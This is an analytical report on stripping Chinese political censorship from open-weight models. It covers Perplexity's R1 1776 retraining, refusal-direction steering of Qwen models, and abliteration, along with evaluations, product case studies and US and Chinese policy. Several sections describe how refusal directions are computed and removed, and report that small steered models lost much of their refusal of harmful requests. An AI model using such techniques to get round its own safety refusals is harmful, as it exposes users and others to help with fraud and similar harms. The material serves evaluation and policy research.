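*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the procedure. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier that recognises text on those topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, leaving out any with personal information. For each prompt, the company produced a factual answer and a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style, then trained R1 on these examples. The training also taught R1 to reason about the censored topics, because its censored replies usually have no reasoning.

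The 40,000 answers largely determine how the new model responds to questions about China. Perplexity described finding accurate, well-reasoned answers as one of its biggest challenges but did not disclose its sources, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*. If another AI model wrote the answers, R1 1776 may have picked up that model's errors and slant.

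Perplexity tested the result on about 1,000 prompts covering frequently censored topics, with a mixture of human and AI judges. The Batch gives these results:

| Model | Answers judged censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 5% |
| o3-mini | About 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

Perplexity's figure for R1 matches Promptfoo's, but it is better evidence of political restriction because the American models answered nearly all of Perplexity's prompts, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined most of Promptfoo's. V3's 73% is much higher than the 13.4% that Naseh and colleagues found. Language may explain part of the difference, since V3 is more restricted in Chinese and Perplexity asked its questions in several languages, while Naseh and colleagues used only English.

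Perplexity's judges looked for evasive or overly sanitised answers, so the test is evidence that R1 1776 answers the questions, but not that its answers are accurate or unbiased.

The retraining did little damage to the model's reasoning. On three of four standard tests of language and mathematics, R1 1776 and R1 scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. On the fourth, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%. AIME has 30 problems, so the gap is about a third of one problem.

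### An independent check of R1 1776

Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 had censored, and R1 1776 censored none of them. They tested R1 1776 through Perplexity's own service instead of running the downloaded weights, so the result strictly applies only to the version Perplexity hosts. It is still the best evidence that retraining can remove this kind of restriction almost completely, at least in English.

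To check whether the new answers were also correct, the researchers needed the original R1's answers to the same questions. They altered the prompts so that R1 would begin its reasoning instead of skipping it. With this change and no change to its weights, R1 answered all but 215 of the 10,030 questions. The researchers then drew a sample of 600 and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, judge which version's answer was more factually accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1 in 58% of cases, and o3 chose it in 62.5%.

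With 600 comparisons, chance would rarely produce a share above 54%, so the judges' preference was real. But it doesn't show how many errors either model made, since one wrong date can decide a comparison between two mostly correct answers. Both judges also come from the same company, and the researchers don't report checking their judgments against those of human readers. The result also favors the researchers' own altered prompt, which they were proposing as a cheap alternative to retraining.

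In one documented error, R1 1776 described Qin Yongmin, a veteran Chinese dissident, as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy published in 2008. GPT-4.1 marked both statements as false. Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed Charter 08 but did not write it. The original R1 gave his history correctly once it answered.

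Both mistakes connect Qin to the best-known episodes of Chinese dissent. A model trained on thousands of answers about censored subjects might well learn to make such connections, though one example isn't enough to show that this happened. For a reader who knows nothing about Qin, R1 1776's answer is arguably worse than R1's usual refusal, because the reader can't tell that anything is wrong.

The comparison also suggests that the retraining mainly got R1 to use facts it had already learned, and that it may have made the model somewhat less accurate. The altered prompt can't fully replace retraining, because it failed on about 2% of questions and depends on knowing how the model lays out its reasoning, which many companies hide.

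### Steering a Qwen model away from refusals

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour while it is running, without retraining it. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) calculated a direction for refusal in Qwen models' activations and shifted the activations away from it as the models wrote their answers. All three work for Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compressed AI models and so has a commercial interest in making Chinese models acceptable to Western customers.

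Another AI model judged the answers. It counted official narratives, changes of subject and omissions as refusals, so the political refusal rates in this table include template answers:

| Model | Political prompts refused, before | Political prompts refused, after | Harmful prompts refused, before | Harmful prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 80 billion parameters | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
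| Qwen, 4 billion, with reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, without reasoning | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

The large model stopped refusing most political prompts but still refused nearly all the harmful ones, such as requests for help with fraud. The small models also lost much of their caution about harm. García-Ferrero and his co-authors suggest that a large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one combines them. They didn't test this, but the loss of caution matters whatever its cause, because small Qwen models account for most of the downloads.

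Even for the large model, the result in the table is the best of eight settings. Under the other seven, the share of harmful prompts it refused fell to between 81% and 92%. The safest setting also reduced the model's score on engineering questions the most, from 76.9% to 67.7% in a test of advanced knowledge. Its scores in school mathematics and in following instructions barely changed.

Some of the political prompts invite insurrection, so García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% a reasonable target. The large model refused only 24%, so it probably answered some requests that they thought a model could properly refuse. Some of the prompts used to calculate the direction came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the method may work less well on political subjects that the collection doesn't cover.

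They did not measure whether the new answers were true. They report that the modified models often give balanced answers, but support this with examples rather than a count.

The same adjustment works in reverse. Pushing the large model towards refusal raised its refusal rate on questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on ordinary requests. One test question was whether Britain's National Health Service was collapsing. A company that hosts an open-weight model could use this method to add political restrictions as easily as to remove them.

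### An edited Qwen that still sides with Beijing on Taiwan

Many of the "uncensored" models that people run at home are made by abliteration, which changes a model's weights to remove or weaken its direction for refusing harmful requests. It adds no new information and does not target politics, although users may expect it to remove political bias.

Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested that expectation on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company Nvidia. Ko, the Taiwanese legislator who had earlier compared 17 models' answers about Taiwan, asked each original model and an abliterated copy the same questions in English, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese. The two Chinese versions differed only in their characters.

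The original Qwen refused to answer 23 of the 27 times it was asked about 1989, and gave the official account the other four times. The edited Qwen never refused, and it was much better at telling true statements about the crackdown from false ones. When asked in Traditional Chinese, the original was about equally likely to agree that the army had fired on civilians (57%) and that it had not (58%). The edited version clearly favoured the true statement in all three scripts.

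The summary of CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". That is wrong for this Qwen model, at least, because the edit added no facts.

On Taiwan, the change was much smaller. Ko used 16 pairs of opposing statements, one consistent with Taiwan's position and one with Beijing's, and estimated how likely each model was to say "yes" to each. The score is the average difference:

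$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{\text{Taiwan}} - p_i^{\text{Beijing}}\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability of a "yes" and *n* is the number of pairs. The score is +1 for a model that always agrees with Taiwan's side and rejects Beijing's, and −1 for one that does the opposite. When asked in Traditional Chinese, the edited Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 0.28 for the statement that Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China and 0.77 for the statement that it is, so that pair contributes about −0.5. Because the score subtracts one probability from the other, a general tendency to answer "yes" mostly cancels out.

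| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |

The edit moved Qwen towards Taiwan's position in every script, but in Traditional Chinese and English it remained much further from that position than the original Bolt. The edited model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. In open answers, it called Taiwan an inalienable or integral part of China 115 times out of 243, down from 166. It sometimes used the Chinese government's names for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil", without attributing them.

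Ko concludes that removing a model's refusals does not remove the claims it has learned to make. This agrees with the earlier result for an edited Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which stopped refusing but gave more answers containing falsehoods.

Some of what remains probably comes from the training text. In Ko's sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, pages mentioning Taiwan used Beijing's vocabulary 3.7 times as often when written in Simplified characters as in Traditional ones. Bolt's probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China was likewise higher in Simplified characters (0.91) than in Traditional ones (0.06). But Bolt is an imperfect control, because Nvidia's documentation lists some post-training data generated with Chinese models, including Qwen.

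Bolt rarely refused these questions even before the edit, which mainly made it say "yes" more often. In Traditional Chinese, the probability that it would call Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51. For one question on whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, the probability of a "yes" also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60. In a pilot with one answer per question, Ko saw only that the answer to this second question had flipped to "yes", which suggested that the edit had exposed a hidden preference for Beijing, but the full experiment did not support this. Anyone who tests an uncensored model with a single yes-or-no question could make the same mistake.

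### How far Ko's result can be trusted

When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" in the question, the edited Qwen's probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic fell to 0.33 in Traditional Chinese and 0.09 in English, but stayed high in Simplified Chinese, at 0.80. Ko suggests that the models may have learned Beijing's claim as a formula tied to the word "Taiwan", so a different name doesn't trigger it.

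Both models were also heavily compressed to run on a single graphics card, with most of their weights stored in about 2 bits each instead of the usual 16. Compression can change a model's answers, so a full-size version might behave differently. The edited Qwen stores 89 of its altered components more precisely than the original does, so the edit is not the only difference between the two.

With only sixteen pairs, the edited Qwen's score of −0.15 in Simplified Chinese has a 95% interval from −0.41 to +0.11, so the model may not lean towards Beijing overall. Some statements concern opinions or predictions, such as whether unification is unstoppable, and have no factual answer. Ko also holds political office in Taiwan and acknowledges that the definition of Taiwan's side reflects the author's own position. These problems affect the scores more than the main observation that a model can stop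 refusing to answer and still recite Beijing's position.

A short instruction had a far larger effect on the edited Qwen than abliteration had on the original. Ko added a four-sentence system prompt stating, among other things, that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state that Beijing does not govern. The score rose to between +0.93 and +0.97 in all three scripts. But the prompt supplied the answers to the test, so the result shows how readily the model follows instructions, not what it would say without them. Ko expects an instruction asserting the opposite to work just as well.

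### The costs of modification

The cost of removing restrictions depends mainly on the method. Naseh and colleagues say academic researchers cannot afford to retrain a model of R1's size. Steering and weight edits cost far less because they need no large training run, but they are less precise.

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot on the non-reasoning 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and applies the steering method so that the chatbot can discuss Chinese politics. If its results match those of García-Ferrero and colleagues, the chatbot will refuse about 55 of every 100 plainly harmful requests, down from 99. The company must then build a filter to catch the harmful requests the chatbot no longer refuses, and pay to run and test it. A system prompt would avoid that cost, but the company would have to write one for each subject and include it in every product.

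The work also has to be repeated for each new release. DeepSeek released R1-0528 just over three months after R1 1776 appeared, and it was stricter than the original R1 in Chinese. Perplexity's training changed only its own copy of R1, so a company using R1 1776 had to choose between keeping an older model and moving to one with its restrictions intact. Steering has the same drawback. A direction calculated for one model doesn't fit the next model's activations, so each release needs a new calculation and new safety tests.

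Removing the restrictions from one model can also remove them from models built on it. Perplexity lists 11 models that other developers have made by training R1 1776 further, though that training may have changed how openly those models answer.

Buyers also have to rely heavily on the makers' own tests. Perplexity chose the questions on which its model, R1 1776, scored perfectly, and Multiverse's employees evaluated their own technique. Interpretic, which reported heavy censorship in Qwen3.8-27B, publishes a modified version of the same model. A company with something to sell may still measure correctly, but outside testing is a useful check. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 and confirmed Perplexity's claim about censorship, but raised doubts about its claim of accuracy.

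### Replacing one viewpoint with another

"Decensoring" could be seen as replacing China's viewpoint with America's, especially when the resulting model is named after the American Revolution. The Batch's editors praised the project for adapting a model to its users' values, which comes close to accepting that objection. García-Ferrero and colleagues deny that they intend to impose a bias, "Western or otherwise", and argue that their method only lets the model use what it has already learned.

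The objection applies more strongly to retraining. Steering and abliteration don't train the model on new answers, so any viewpoint it expresses comes from its earlier training. Perplexity retrained its model on 40,000 answers of undisclosed origin, all on subjects that China censors. The procedure did not target subjects that the US government, or any other government besides China's, would prefer a model to avoid.

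Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether the original R1, with the altered prompt, or R1 1776 gave answers closer to those of o3-mini-high. It chose the original R1 in 70% of cases. This is indirect evidence that Perplexity did not simply teach R1 to talk like an OpenAI model, since one would then expect R1 1776 to be closer. But R1 1776 could also be further away because it is more hostile to China than o3-mini-high is, or because it makes more mistakes.

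A more direct test would include both true and false accusations against the Chinese government. A model that had only lost its restrictions should reject the false ones, while one trained to criticise China would tend to accept both.

The objection is also more serious for some questions than for others. It is documented that the army fired on civilians in 1989, and a model that says so hasn't adopted an American opinion. Whether Taiwan is a country depends partly on the definition of a country, and people in Taiwan disagree about how to describe its status. A developer who trains a model to answer that question has to choose a position or teach the model to explain several.

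Tests used to certify a model as free of Beijing's influence can themselves push it towards a particular answer. Ko checked the open answers against keyword lists from two benchmarks, one of which was Ko's own. The original Bolt gave 89 answers that failed, but an AI assistant that coded them judged that 64 of the 89 did not assert Beijing's position. Most of those 64 described the claim to Taiwan as Beijing's or denied it. A developer who kept adjusting a model until it passed would teach it not to mention that Beijing claims Taiwan, which would leave users less informed about the dispute.

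## Case reports: products, national models and government decisions

Companies rarely advertise which model a product uses. Most known cases of reuse became public through an executive's remarks, a congressional inquiry or someone reading a configuration file. The last column of the table describes the finished product or model, not the Chinese model it is built on.

| Product or model | Chinese source | Main use | Political answers |
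|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's assistant | Qwen, among others | Customer service | Unknown |
| Uber Eats search | Qwen | Finding food | Unknown |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Kimi | Writing code | Unknown |
| Boox's assistant | A Chinese model | General questions | Censored |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | DeepSeek V3 | General, in Japanese | Unknown |
| Abeja's model | Qwen | General | Unknown |
| SEA-LION | Qwen | General, in Southeast Asia | Unknown |
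| GeoGPT | Qwen | Geology | Disputed |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | Some training data made with Qwen | General | Mixed, depending on the script |

"Unknown" doesn't mean "probably censored". Tests of copies have shown that further training can preserve a restriction, weaken it or remove it.

### American companies

Airbnb is the best documented case. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in autumn 2025 that the company's new customer service agent used 13 models, including an Alibaba model he called "fast and cheap", according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating Airbnb's use of Chinese models. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the committees it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Chinese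 models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the same investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company pays a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models. CBS News reports that Uber also uses Qwen, as part of the search in Uber Eats.

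Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi. The main political concern for a coding tool is that it may write less secure code when the user names certain customers, a concern CrowdStrike raised about R1. Booz Allen found no such change in Kimi K2.5 when the customer was an American agency, but that finding is weak evidence about Composer 2, which Anysphere trained further.

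It is unclear whether anyone has systematically tested any of these products with political questions. In their letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China inferred from CrowdStrike's result that Qwen "introduces identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same content rules. But CrowdStrike tested R1 on writing code, while Airbnb uses Qwen to answer guests. A developer's legal obligations are a reason to test its model, but they don't predict the result. Z.ai is also subject to those rules, and its GLM 5.2 wrote posts critical of China about as readily as American models did.

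### Where a restriction would surface

How often users encounter a restriction depends mainly on what they ask. Suppose a product gives *N* answers a day, a share *p* of them touch on Chinese politics, and the model restricts a share *r* of those. The expected number of restricted answers a day is

$$E = N \times p \times r$$

Airbnb's *p* is not public. If it were one in 100,000 and the model restricted half of those answers, 80,000 exchanges a day would produce one restricted answer every two or three days. A homework assistant with the same traffic might get one question in 200 about Chinese history or politics. If the model restricted half of those answers too, it would give 200 restricted answers a day.

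A delivery search gives a model even less opportunity to censor, because it commonly uses the model to turn queries and menus into numbers and match them, so there is no written answer to refuse or slant. Customer service for travellers is a little more exposed to censorship. DeepSeek refused Pan and Xu's request for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and an Airbnb guest could easily ask about visiting Tibet. Summaries of support calls are probably safer, since Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when R1 summarised politically sensitive articles.

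The Decoder reports that Boox, a maker of e-readers, switched its AI assistant to a Chinese model, after which the assistant blocked "Winnie the Pooh", a nickname used to mock Xi Jinping, and denied the Uyghur genocide. After a public backlash, Boox went back to OpenAI's technology. This is the clearest case of a restriction reaching customers in a finished product. However, it is weak evidence that the censorship is in the model's weights, because the blocked phrase suggests a filter in the service, and the denial could have come from either the model or hidden instructions.

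Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) warns that users may also get answers about the United States that favour Beijing. It also describes how the China Media Project got Qwen3 to explain how it answers questions about China's reputation. The model replied that it had to "follow specific guidelines" to keep the answer positive. A model can invent such an explanation, so the reply doesn't prove that Alibaba wrote those guidelines.

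Censorship is harder to notice in a teaching tool because pupils ask about subjects they don't yet know. According to CBS News, Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests. A 14-year-old preparing a presentation might not notice the omission, though an adult who followed the news probably would. If a school system adopted one product for every class, the same omission could appear in thousands of essays.

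### Publicly funded models in Japan and Singapore

Japan's government supports domestic AI development through a programme called GENIAC. Under this programme, the internet company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 on March 17, 2026, describing it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. On the model card, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community" and lists 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek V3.

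Less than a day after Rakuten announced the model, developers found "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file, according to the technology site KOCPC. Other settings, including the number of layers, also matched V3. The argument that followed was partly about DeepSeek's licence, which allows reuse but requires developers to keep its notice. KOCPC reports that Rakuten had removed the licence text.

KOCPC calls Rakuten's model a repackaged V3, but the configuration file isn't enough to establish that. The file describes only the model's structure, so it would be the same whether Rakuten had trained V3 heavily on Japanese text or hardly at all. A company could also, in principle, train new weights from scratch with that structure. Rakuten probably started from V3's weights, since it mentions open-source work. Anyone could check by comparing the two models' weights, which are public.

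It is unclear whether anyone has tested Rakuten AI 3.0 for political restrictions, and the result is hard to predict. V3 was less restricted than R1 in the tests by SpeechMap and by Naseh and colleagues, but neither test used Japanese, and Rakuten's own training may have made its model more or less restricted.

Another GENIAC model, from the company Abeja, and Singapore's flagship model, SEA-LION, are both built on Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. It would help to know whether each model's developers started from a base model or from one that Alibaba had already post-trained.

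SEA-LION would be especially worth testing because several Southeast Asian countries have territorial disputes with China. If it gave only China's side in Filipino or Vietnamese, as the Chinese models in NewsGuard's test did on a disputed reef, a model funded with Singapore's public money would be presenting China's case to citizens of countries with rival claims. Neither the disputes nor NewsGuard's results show that SEA-LION does this.

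### GeoGPT and Nvidia's Nemotron

GeoGPT, a chatbot for earth scientists, is based partly on Qwen. In 2024, before DeepSeek became widely known, geologists complained that the chatbot might bring Chinese censorship into international research. Its developers replied that they had seen no state censorship in their tests. Both could be right, because most questions about rock layers aren't political. Geology becomes political when it involves mining accidents, pollution or maps of disputed territory, so a useful test would include questions on those subjects and compare GeoGPT's answers with those of a geological chatbot that uses another model.

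Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt is indirectly connected to Qwen through its post-training data, which Nvidia's model card lists as including "Synthetic Identity Data", a set made with two Qwen models. In Ko's tests, Bolt attributed the official names for the 1989 protests to the government, but it came much closer to Beijing's position on Taiwan in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional Chinese or English. Statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no gap between scripts, so the Taiwan result isn't simply due to Bolt performing worse in Simplified Chinese.

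When Ko asked Bolt in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, the original and edited versions avoided the question in 8 of 12 cases combined by replying that Nvidia's researchers had trained them. This reply was always in Simplified characters, even when the question was in Traditional ones. The original version once said in English that its position was "based on the One China principle".

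The evidence doesn't establish that the Qwen-generated data is to blame. The sentence about Nvidia most likely comes from Nvidia's own post-training data, and Ko could not tell whether the Qwen-generated set contains it. Ordinary web text could explain the difference between scripts. The American models that Osmonbekov describes also favoured Beijing more in Chinese, and they have no known comparable link to Qwen. Nvidia could test whether the Qwen-generated data is responsible by repeating the post-training without it. Nvidia's own bias testing covered only English, in which Bolt scored much better.

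### Effects on readers

Pan and Xu, Naseh and colleagues, and the US government's CAISI measured what models write, but not what readers then know or believe. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard warns that wider adoption could normalise narratives controlled by the Chinese state. This prediction about readers is plausible, but it is based on a test of models.

An experiment could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning people to read an accurate answer, a refusal or a reframed answer about the same event, then testing their knowledge of it a week later. If 60% of those who read the accurate answer and 50% of those who read the reframed one could state the main fact, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

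Some people in the refusal group might look for the answer elsewhere and become well informed, while others might give up. Without data on these outcomes, audits can't show whether a model that often refuses does more harm than one that omits information without saying so.

### Early restrictions on DeepSeek

In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan restricted government use of DeepSeek, mainly for security reasons. Italy's data protection authority acted on behalf of the general public and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' personal data, because it considered the company's account of its data practices inadequate. The Free Press Journal, summarising an East Asia Forum article, blurs this difference by reporting that all three barred DeepSeek from government systems.

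Concerns about personal data apply most strongly to DeepSeek's app and website. Blocking those does little about censorship in products built on the weights.

In the United States, a Department of Homeland Security order bars DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

### The American debate of 2026

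The Trump administration considered wider measures but, as of early December 2026, had not banned American companies from using Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department examined putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes this as effectively blocking American access to their technology without a licence. But Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the list and anyone can still download its weights, which suggests that listing a company does not block access to its models.

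By July, officials were considering procurement rules, cybersecurity warnings and other pressure to discourage adoption without an outright ban, according to the same article. In November they discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, and The Straits Times carried the report as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. With disclosure, outside researchers would at least know which products to test.

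Congress has focused on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. Section 1651, a Senate proposal for the annual defence bill, would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the section also covers derivatives whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model.

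That definition depends on a model's origin, not its behaviour. It would presumably cover even Perplexity's R1 1776. Whether it would cover Nvidia's Bolt depends on how much Qwen-generated data counts as "substantially". An American model with no Chinese ancestry would be allowed even if it repeated Beijing's claims in Simplified Chinese.

On November 20, the two House committees published the results of their investigation, with 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also call for a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt.

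The Senate's proposed ban was still undecided in early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to add new curbs on chip sales to the defence bill but had not released its final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both committee chairmen are Republicans, and Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most of the recommendations will therefore need support from a new majority.

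The only new federal rule from that autumn to take effect restricts Chinese developers rather than users of their models. Since November 19, it has covered certain overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators need permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. The rule could delay new models from Moonshot and Zhipu, but it does not affect weights that companies have already downloaded.

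### Beijing's position

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending for the first time. He urged countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many observers took this as an endorsement of open-weight releases, but Webster points out that Xi's next theme was security and control. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, which predates today's language models. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

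The day before, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes the organization as part of a diplomatic campaign to offer AI as an "international public good", especially to developing countries. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. If those rules include political content, they could close the gap that the Interim Measures leave for published weights.

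A draft from October points more clearly towards control. The commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights and core technology of the most advanced models, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. A model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times the estimate for the largest Chinese models so far;
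- it had at least two trillion parameters, as four recent Chinese models do, including Kimi K3;
- it ranked among the world's top ten in public evaluations, on measures that include capability and volume of use.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so existing copies of Qwen and DeepSeek would remain available. Most new small models would fall below the first two limits, but a very popular one could meet the third. Exporters had to begin registering covered exports immediately, while the ministries collected comments on the draft.

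These policies show that the Chinese government wants foreigners to use Chinese models and wants to control the best ones, but not that it wants to export the political restrictions. Companies may need those restrictions only for the Chinese market.

### Arguments about restricting use

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China warn mainly about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models could be harder to remove because developers can rename and adapt them. DoorDash estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

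The committees also argue that when companies use a model, they import the priorities and assumptions of whoever trained it. The experiments on copies give this some support, but the committees apply their claim about "influence" to every use, including routing support tickets, where politics hardly arises.

Chesky defended Airbnb's use of Chinese AI by telling Bloomberg that no Chinese company has access to any of Airbnb's data (*Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The committees accept that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. They also accept that American developers don't yet offer the same combination of price, performance and flexibility, so a ban would impose real costs on companies whose customers may never encounter a political restriction.

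A ban on corporate or government use would not remove all the dangers in the committees' report. For example, the committees warn about hackers who reportedly breached South Korean banks with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and an American procurement rule wouldn't stop criminals from using such tools.

A rule based on a product's answers would target political restrictions better than one based on the model it was built from. An education ministry buying a homework assistant, for example, could require the vendor to submit answers to several hundred questions about China in every language its pupils use, and to repeat the test whenever it changes the model. The ministry should also ask which model the product uses, since Rakuten's description of its own product did not make that obvious.

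## Whether the restrictions themselves affected adoption

Qwen and DeepSeek models have spread around the world with their political restrictions, but that alone doesn't show whether the restrictions slowed adoption, helped it or had no effect. If they had no effect, they spread by hitchhiking, a term from genetics. A gene variant that does nothing useful can become common because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit both. Similarly, a restriction could spread because it comes with a cheap and capable model, even if hardly any users want or mind the restriction.

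An article in East Asia Forum argues that Chinese developers lose users because of the restrictions. It calls this loss a "stability tax", according to a summary in The Free Press Journal. China excels in electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels, but the article argues that generative AI is different because its value lies in open-ended language, which the government wants to control.

The restrictions may also have helped adoption indirectly. A Chinese developer has to satisfy the regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the public in China, and revenue and official support from China help pay for models that foreigners download for free. If Qwen's developer had not complied, Qwen might have been weaker or might not have existed.

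### Spreading without an advantage

In 1970 the American geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes in a population. It also works for AI models in use:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is 1 for a deployment of a restricted model and 0 for any other, so its average, *z̄*, is the restricted share. Growth, *w*, is the number of deployments each original one has become by the end of the period, and *w̄* is its average. The first term is the change in the restricted share from restricted deployments growing faster or slower than others. The second is the change from copies gaining or losing the restriction.

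In an invented example, 20 of 100 deployments are restricted. The restricted ones triple to 60 while the other 80 stay at 80, so the total grows by a factor of 1.4. The covariance between restriction and growth is 0.32, and the first term is 0.32/1.4, or 0.23. This raises the restricted share from 20% to 43% (60 of 140). If a third of the 60 restricted deployments then lose their restrictions through further training, the second term is −0.14 and the share rises only to 29% (40 of 140).

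The equation doesn't explain why the restricted deployments tripled. Suppose that growth depends on the restriction and on whether the model is cheap (*q* = 1) or not (*q* = 0):

$$w = a + bz + cq$$

$$\text{Cov}(w,z) = b\,\text{Var}(z) + c\,\text{Cov}(q,z)$$

Here *b* is the effect of the restriction itself, and *c* is the effect of being cheap. If the restricted models are also the only cheap ones, Var(*z*) and Cov(*q*, *z*) are both 0.16. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 2, users ignore the restriction, but the covariance between restriction and growth is still 0.32 and the restricted share still more than doubles. With *b* = −1 and *c* = 3, the covariance is again 0.32, even though the restriction drives users away and the cheap models would have quadrupled without it.

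The rise of Chinese models in the download figures is therefore consistent with both hitchhiking and a stability tax. To tell the two apart, researchers need cheap, capable models without the restriction. If downloads of these models grow as fast as downloads of the restricted ones, *b* is close to zero, and if they grow faster, the restriction slows adoption.

### R1 compared with R1 1776

Perplexity's modified version of R1 nearly provides this comparison. Perplexity gave the weights away, as DeepSeek had, and the full model needs the same hardware as R1. Perplexity also made a 70-billion-parameter Llama version, the same size as one of DeepSeek's distilled models. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, these two smaller models score the same on competition mathematics (70%) and almost the same on advanced science (about 65%), while the censorship score is 80.53 for DeepSeek's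 model and 0.2 for Perplexity's.

People who disliked the restrictions and had no other reason to choose between the versions should have picked Perplexity's. Very few did:

| Count | Original | Perplexity's version | Originals per modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, full-size model, one month in 2025 | 1.21 million | 12,100 | 100 |
| Hugging Face, 70-billion-parameter version, one month in 2025 | 345,000 | 2,000 | About 170 |
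| Ollama, all sizes, total by December 2025 | 74.5 million | 156,400 | About 480 |
| Ollama, all sizes, total by about May 2026 | 85 million | 401,200 | About 210 |

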